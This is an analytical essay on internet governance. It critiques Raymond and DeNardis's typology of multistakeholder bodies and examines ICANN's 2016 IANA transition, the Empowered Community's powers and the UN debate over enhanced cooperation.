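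A more serious problem is that Raymond and DeNardis classify the ITU as a whole after insisting that nobody should classify internet governance that way. If they had separated the ITU's standards work, which they admit is partly polyarchic, from its treaties, they might have found one multistakeholder activity and one hierarchical activity in the same organization.

### IOSCO

IOSCO had 198 members in three categories. Ordinary members were mostly national securities regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Associate members were other government agencies and intergovernmental organizations such as the World Bank. Affiliate members included stock exchanges and industry bodies that regulate their own members. Members' rights to attend meetings, speak and vote differed by category, which suggests heterogeneous polyarchy.

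A private self-regulatory body could become an ordinary member of IOSCO if it was the main securities regulator in its jurisdiction. It would then have the same formal standing as the US Securities and Exchange Commission and would outrank the World Bank, government agencies with associate membership, and other private bodies. Authority in IOSCO depended on a member's regulatory role, not on whether it was public or private. Raymond and DeNardis admit that this complicates their typology and that they may eventually have to extend it.

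This probably explains why IOSCO changed columns. In 2013, DeNardis and Raymond stressed that a full vote could make private bodies equal to states, and put IOSCO in the same column as the IETF. In 2015, they gave more weight to the differences between membership categories. They did not explain the change or report any new IOSCO rule, so they seem to have moved IOSCO because they interpreted it differently.

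Raymond and DeNardis classify the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials only tentatively. Its members belong to seven chambers of equal weight, with three for firms, three for civil society, and one shared by governments, intergovernmental organizations and academics. Raymond and DeNardis call this relatively homogeneous because no class has a special kind of power, even though governments have far fewer votes than firms. A body can apparently be homogeneous even when its participants hold the same kind of power in very different amounts, unlike the citizens with one vote each in their original example.

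### The Global Compact

Kofi Annan launched the Global Compact in 2000. Member companies promise to support principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and to report on what they have done. More than 100 local networks of companies, NGOs, universities and government bodies help the members. An advisory board has separate groups for business, civil society, labour and the United Nations. Raymond and DeNardis classify the Compact as heterogeneous because these groups have different roles, but consider it the least hierarchical of their three heterogeneous cases.

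Raymond and DeNardis concede that the Compact is governance only in a loose sense, since nobody can enforce its principles. Companies comply, if they do, because of market pressure, public criticism and the standing of the norms. This makes the Compact hard to distinguish from the Internet Governance Forum, which they exclude because it discusses policy without making it. The best argument for treating the two differently is that companies in the Compact accept specific commitments that critics can hold them to, while participants in the Forum don't have to.

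The 2013 table listed three classes for the Compact and omitted only states. By 2015 Raymond and DeNardis had added them, noting that states established the programme through a General Assembly resolution, helped to fund it and gave it diplomatic support. But founding and funding a body doesn't mean taking part in its decisions, and the advisory board had no group for states. The addition is especially odd because the 2015 article dropped the 2013 clause that counted indirect involvement. Government bodies' participation in the local networks is a better reason to include states, but Raymond and DeNardis already knew about it when they left states out in 2013.

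### Formal rules and actual power

Classifying bodies by their rules lets other people check the result. This advantage is smaller than it looks, since Raymond and DeNardis changed their classifications of IOSCO and the Global Compact within two years. A more common objection is that formal rules miss actual power, as Hofmann's example of ICANN's staff illustrates.

Raymond and DeNardis acknowledge that anyone may join the IETF, but that to have any effect a participant needs technical expertise, good English, money for travel and familiarity with the group's customs. An engineer at a large American company is likely to have all four, while a consumer advocate from a poor country may have none. Classifying the IETF as a homogeneous polyarchy does not capture this difference.

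Malcolm, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed four criteria that go further. He thought it pointless to redefine "multistakeholder" and asked instead whether a body includes people in a way that gives its policies democratic legitimacy. The body should have access to the views of everyone with a significant interest in a problem, and some way to balance the participants' power so that they can agree on policies in the public interest. The body and its participants should be accountable to each other. It should also have the authority to act at each stage of governance, or a link to an institution that has it.

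Malcolm's criterion on access covers the barriers at the IETF, because he expects a body to seek out and fund people who would otherwise be absent. His criterion on balance implies that equal formal power may be a defect. He argues that when the OECD sets standards for consumer privacy, it should listen to a company like Facebook, which makes money from personal data, but should not let the company override governments and civil society. Homogeneous polyarchy is therefore no better in principle than heterogeneous polyarchy. Which is better depends on whether the differences in power suit the issue.

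The typology does not include accountability. Malcolm wants independent review of the body and wants participants to show whom or what they represent. How much proof they should give depends on the setting. The IETF judges a proposal on its merits whether it comes from a professor or a 14-year-old hacker, while civil society groups seeking accreditation from the UN's Economic and Social Council must submit substantial evidence of their activities.

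Malcolm's test for authority is less strict than the 2015 typology's. He accepts a body that only drafts policy, as long as the draft goes to an institution with the power to adopt it. His example is the Marco Civil, Brazil's law on internet rights, which a wide range of groups helped draft before parliament passed it. Raymond and DeNardis would have to determine whether those groups shared authority or only advised the legislators. The Internet Governance Forum does badly on both approaches because it makes no decisions and has only weak links to bodies that do.

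Malcolm gives no thresholds for his four criteria and doesn't score any organization on all of them. Two people could easily disagree about whether a body had balanced its participants' power, or about what the public interest required. His criteria are better than the typology for judging fairness, but those judgments would be harder to check.

Madeline Carr, a scholar of international politics, is more interested in whom the whole system benefits than in improving individual bodies. In *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance* (2015), she argues that the multistakeholder model mostly reinforces the power of the United States and of governments and companies with similar interests. She draws on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who held that dominant groups rule partly by persuading others to accept their view of the world. In her account, the model's supporters have tied it so closely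 to freedom and democracy that opposing the model looks like opposing those values.

Some of Carr's evidence concerns who takes part. When the International Chamber of Commerce's internet policy group proposed five business representatives for a committee connected with the 2014 summit in Brazil, all five were Americans working for American companies. More than two-thirds of the 60 organizations at a civil society meeting before the summit came from the West or Brazil. Civil society groups then made net neutrality a priority at the summit and felt they had made no progress. Carr concludes that their presence gives the process legitimacy without giving them much influence.

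Carr thinks American officials and American companies largely want the same things, which challenges the typology at a basic level. Raymond and DeNardis count classes of actors, so a body with both groups has two. If Carr is right, the second class adds little diversity and may simply add to American power. The typology also doesn't account for nationality, so a committee of five American companies is classified the same way as one with companies from five continents.

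Carr also uses the task breakdown from the Bali paper, noting that civil society is not the main actor for any of the tasks. That is a fair point about advocacy groups, but it is less clear for civil society as Raymond and DeNardis define it. Their category includes individuals, and the IETF, which performs several of the tasks, formally consists of individuals. The table also lists institutions, so it does not show how much influence civil society has inside ICANN or the W3C.

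Carr's evidence on representation is stronger than her claim about consent. The split in Dubai, which followed a vigorous American campaign against the new treaty text, shows that many governments had not accepted the American view. Her account of civil society is also hard to test, because she treats advocacy groups' agreement with the United States as a sign of American dominance and their defeats when they disagree as a sign of their weakness. Cases in which civil society opposed both the American government and American companies and won would be a better test, but she does not look for any.

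## ICANN before and after the IANA transition, and what the authors' work contributed

Until 2016, a single US government agency had to approve every change to the root zone file. In their Bali paper, DeNardis and Raymond called this "mono-stakeholder authority" and gave it as an example of internet governance that was not multistakeholder. The end of that arrangement is a good test of their claim that changing an institution's form requires changing its procedural rules. The ICANN community spent about two years rewriting the organization's rules before the United States gave up its role.

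### The handover

On 14 March 2014, the NTIA announced that it intended to give up its oversight of the IANA functions and asked ICANN to organize the drafting of a transition plan. The plan had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who use the IANA services, and keep the internet open. The NTIA also said it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement, which excluded the ITU.

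The communities responsible for domain names, addresses and protocol numbers each wrote a proposal for their own records, and a coordination group combined the three. A separate working group dealt with ICANN's accountability. The NTIA could have given the IANA contract to another organization, and many participants wanted something to replace that pressure on ICANN's board.

ICANN sent the finished plans to the NTIA in March 2016, and on 9 June the NTIA announced that they met its conditions. Some Republicans in Congress tried to stop the transfer, and four states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it. The NTIA's role ended on 1 October 2016. A new affiliate of ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), now performs the IANA functions, and changes to the root zone file no longer need a government's approval.

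### The new rules

The main invention was the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's constituent groups can overrule its board on certain matters. The bylaws, quoted in ICANN (2016), describe it as a nonprofit association under California law. Its five participants are the three supporting organizations and the advisory committees for individual users and governments. The committees for security specialists and root server operators have no vote in it.

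ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* and ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee's *GAC's Involvement in the Empowered Community Administration (ECA)* (2025) set out nine powers. The Empowered Community can:

- appoint directors and remove them individually, except for the president
- recall the whole board
- reject budgets, operating plans and strategic plans
- reject changes to standard bylaws
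- approve or refuse changes to fundamental bylaws and the articles of incorporation
- reject certain decisions about the governance of PTI
- make the board look again at recommendations from reviews of PTI that it has turned down
- challenge a board decision through reconsideration, mediation or independent review
- inspect ICANN's records and have its conduct investigated

According to ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025), the fundamental bylaws cover ICANN's mission, the selection of directors, the accountability mechanisms, support for the IANA functions, and the rules for amending the bylaws. Before the transition, the board could amend any bylaw by itself with a two-thirds vote.

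Most of these powers let the community block the board's decisions or replace the board, but not decide in its place. Under an early draft by ICANN's accountability working group, the community could reject a bylaw change as often as it liked but could not rewrite it. The working group also considered making the community ICANN's sole member, which would have given it broad statutory rights under California law. BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* reports that the final settlement rejected this design. The Empowered Community instead became the "sole designator" of directors, who owe their duties to ICANN rather than to the groups that nominated them.

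As BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* explains, an individual who wants to use the powers must first petition one of the five participants. Most contested actions then need the support of at least one other participant before they reach a community forum and a final vote, which has high thresholds. The participants' representatives can only pass on notices and count decisions.

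The Empowered Community held its first forum in June 2017. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017) describes the subject, a proposal to let a new board committee handle requests to reconsider ICANN's decisions. ICANN's *Empowered Community Approval Action Community Forum* (2026) records another forum in June 2026. The board had approved amendments to Articles 17 and 18 that year, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Notice to the ASO Community on Approval Action Community Forum*. Those articles set up a separate committee and the reviews that check PTI's performance. The board supported both sets of changes, so these cases are a poor guide to how the Empowered Community would fare in an open conflict with the board.

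Governments gained a vote in the Empowered Community and a little more influence over the board, which once needed only a simple majority to reject GAC advice. In 2014 ICANN proposed raising the threshold to two-thirds. *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Not to Adopt Proposed Amendment* (CircleID, 2014) presented the objection of an applicant for the .africa domain, which had an obvious interest because governments had advised ICANN to turn it down. ICANN eventually settled on 60 percent for consensus advice. If all 16 voting members of the board vote, a rejection now takes 10 votes, up from nine. The 2014 proposal would have required 11.

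One extra vote hardly makes the advice binding, but BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* argues that rejecting it creates mounting difficulties, including delay, repeated negotiation, diplomatic friction, and the risk that governments will pursue the same policy through their own laws. The board went against governments in 2011, when it approved the .xxx domain for pornography. It deferred to them over Amazon's application for .amazon, and an independent panel later faulted it for not judging the merits itself. Both decisions came before the 60 percent rule, which suggests that governments' influence never depended much on the threshold.

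The bylaws also stop governments from using their influence twice. If the board acts on the GAC's consensus advice and the Empowered Community challenges the decision, the GAC cannot vote on the challenge.

### Does ICANN move in the table?

| Decision | Before October 2016 | Since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the root zone file | The NTIA authorizes each change | No government authorization |
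| Rejecting the GAC's consensus advice | Simple majority of the board | At least 60 percent of the board |
| Amending the fundamental bylaws | The board alone | The board and the Empowered Community |
| Adopting a budget | The board alone | The board, unless the Empowered Community rejects it |
| Removing the whole board | No community power | The Empowered Community can recall it |

ICANN remains a heterogeneous polyarchy after the transition because the same classes of actors take part and their formal powers still differ. The task of controlling changes to the root zone file was outside the table while one state performed it alone. It now belongs in ICANN's cell because ICANN's own rules govern it.

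Raymond and DeNardis had allowed for this, noting that an institution may change its rules without needing a new classification. But if the NTIA had let its contract lapse and ICANN had left its bylaws alone, the root zone task would have moved to the same cell and ICANN would have stayed in it, although its board would have had far fewer checks on its power. The typology is too coarse to distinguish that outcome from the one ICANN's community negotiated, so one has to compare the rules themselves to see the difference.

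The case also gives little independent support to the claim that changing an institution's form requires changing its rules. Raymond and DeNardis define the form by the rules, so no case could contradict the claim. It is more useful as advice about what to study. Someone who followed it would have paid less attention to the NTIA's announcement and more to the working group on accountability, which made most of the lasting changes inside ICANN.

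### Was it a multistakeholder success?

A representative of ICANN called the transition "an outstanding example" of enhanced cooperation. The term "enhanced cooperation" comes from the 2005 Tunis summit, whose final document called for it so that governments could carry out their roles in internet policy on an equal footing. IT for Change's *Questionnaire issued by the CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* traces the term to demands from most countries other than the United States for international oversight of the root zone and for a mechanism to give all governments equal standing.

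In a November 2016 paper, Richard Hill, a former ITU official, rejected ICANN's description. The paper appears in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Contributions from WGEC members to the guiding questions agreed during first meeting* (2017). Hill objected that the United States had set the conditions without consulting the public, and that ICANN had run a process about its own accountability. He said the workload was so heavy that only dedicated participants could have much influence, and that people with a commercial interest dominated the discussions. He also noted that ICANN remained under American jurisdiction. In letters exchanged in June 2016, ICANN had promised not to reassign .edu, .gov, .mil or .us without the NTIA's written approval. Hill wanted ICANN to make the same promise to every government about its own country's domain.

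The objections to the conditions and the workload are serious, and classifying ICANN's finished rules would miss both. Hill's claim that governments had a purely advisory role in ICANN was out of date, because the GAC had gained its vote in the Empowered Community the month before. American law still binds ICANN, but this gives the United States less control than a veto over each change to the root zone file.

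The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller questioned the word "multistakeholder" itself. In his keynote *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (Internet Governance Project, 2024), he recalls that people never used the word when they were founding ICANN, but often spoke of "privatization". The Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* had rejected top-down regulation by governments. It led to a plan for a global internet community to govern itself through private contracts and a California non-profit. If this was the model, the NTIA's departure completed a plan to keep governments from running the domain name system, and bringing different classes of actors together was secondary.

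ICANN's comparison of its old and new bylaws shows that the new text commits it to multistakeholder processes "led by the private sector", while "duly taking into account" the advice of governments. The bylaws count civil society, academics and end users as part of the private sector, so the main division is between governments and everyone else. Raymond and DeNardis's table does not show this division. A body in which governments held the strongest powers could fall in the same cell as one in which private groups did, provided that both included the same classes of actor and neither was a hierarchy.

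### Five views of legitimate procedure

People disagreed about the transition partly because they had different ideas about how to make rules for the internet. Raymond and DeNardis identify five partly overlapping views. Members of the OECD, most of them rich democracies, favour the rule of law, cooperation among states and regular consultation with stakeholders. Over about twenty years they have also come to rely more on industry self-regulation.

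China and Russia stress sovereignty and the privileges of great powers, with little or no consultation of stakeholders. Raymond and DeNardis call this the Shanghai Cooperation Organization view, after a security organization to which both countries belong. The G-77, a coalition of developing countries, also defends sovereignty, but largely because many of its members are former colonies and relatively weak states. They often lack technical experts and prefer institutions they know, such as the ITU, where every state has an equal vote.

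The other two views come from outside diplomacy. Engineers expect open discussion and voluntary standards. The ground rules of the early process for publishing internet standards were that "anyone could say anything and that nothing was official". Companies are used to boards that answer to shareholders, managers who answer to boards, and private contracts with outsiders. ICANN uses the corporate approach when it delegates work to domain registries by contract.

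Raymond and DeNardis advised the parties to find a working compromise on procedure before trying to settle substantive issues. They thought negotiators were otherwise unlikely to resolve disputes over who gets what.

The transition followed this order in one sense, because the NTIA set the terms in March 2014 and ICANN's community then worked out the details. But the holders of the five views had not agreed on those terms. The NTIA ruled out any intergovernmental solution, though many G-77 members wanted one, and it could do so because it held the contract. The engineers and companies had less to give up, since the working groups and the contracts that followed suited their usual methods. A compromise among all five camps may therefore be unnecessary when one party already holds the authority and most of the people who do the work accept its terms.

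The UN's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation had no such advantage. It had 22 member states and 20 other participants from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities, and intergovernmental organizations. It met five times between September 2016 and January 2018 and, according to UNCTAD's *Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues*, could not agree on recommendations. Digital Watch's *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2017) describes the split at its third meeting. Most developed countries and industry representatives saw no need for new institutions, while many developing countries and some civil society groups thought the existing ones were neglecting important issues such as security.

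This looks like the kind of deadlock that Raymond and DeNardis predicted, but it may have another explanation. Hill (2018) wrote in *Comments regarding the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* that one camp believed the current mechanisms were working well. People who are satisfied with the existing rules have little reason to bargain over new ones, whatever they think about procedure. Hill, who had been a member, also reported disagreements within civil society and within business, which makes it harder to assign one view of procedure to each kind of participant.

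Enhanced cooperation was contentious again during the World Summit's 20-year review, which ended in December 2025. CircleID's *Just Say What You Mean*, a statement to the diplomats who led the review, warned that proposed language on the subject was risky. The speaker also asked to talk directly with governments, as participants had done before the original summit.

People were still arguing over the phrase after two decades, which supports Raymond and DeNardis's view that unresolved procedural disputes keep coming back. But the 2005 negotiations also count against their advice to settle procedure first. Governments agreed on a final document and created the Internet Governance Forum partly because each side could read the vague wording in its own way. If they had insisted on resolving the procedural questions beforehand, they might well have agreed on nothing.

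The five views may not converge soon. In *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, Taggart and Abraham find that multistakeholderism has spread only to a limited extent globally, and examine what might happen to it as the liberal international order ends. If its spread has depended on that order, more consultation and conferences are unlikely to win over the states that reject it.

### Evidence of influence

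There is no known evidence that the transition's working groups used the typology or that anyone applied it in testimony to Congress. The working groups had to decide who should hold which powers, a question the typology also addresses, but they would have faced that question anyway. The accountability group published its first draft before Raymond and DeNardis's article appeared in May 2015. Its members could have read the Bali paper, but there is no known evidence that it affected their work.

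The article reached a policy audience. The Global Commission on Internet Governance reprinted it in *Who Runs the Internet?*, a volume that also included a chapter on the legal mechanisms of the transition. The reprint is weak evidence of independent interest, because DeNardis was the commission's research director and CIGI, which helped run the commission, had supported the research.

A submission from India is better evidence. In late 2016, Nagaraj and Bhavana, two researchers at the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, cited the Bali paper in *Contribution to the guiding questions agreed during first meeting of the WGEC*, their advice to the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation. They used it to show that multistakeholder governance takes several forms, depending on the actors involved and how authority is distributed among them, but they did not classify any institution. Like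 the Bali paper, their submission recommended matching policy issues with suitable forms of governance, though it connected this idea with contributions to an earlier UN process.

The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Contributions from Observers to the guiding questions agreed during first meeting* (2017) lists their submission as one of ten. Since the working group never agreed on recommendations, the submission had no visible effect on UN policy. UNCTAD's website also has a copy of the Bali paper itself, but the copy does not show who submitted it or to which body.

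Malcolm cites the 2015 article in arguing that a simple multistakeholder label is too crude. This citation, like those by Hofmann and Carr, shows that other researchers found Raymond and DeNardis's criticism or list of tasks useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used the 22 forms to design or reform an institution.
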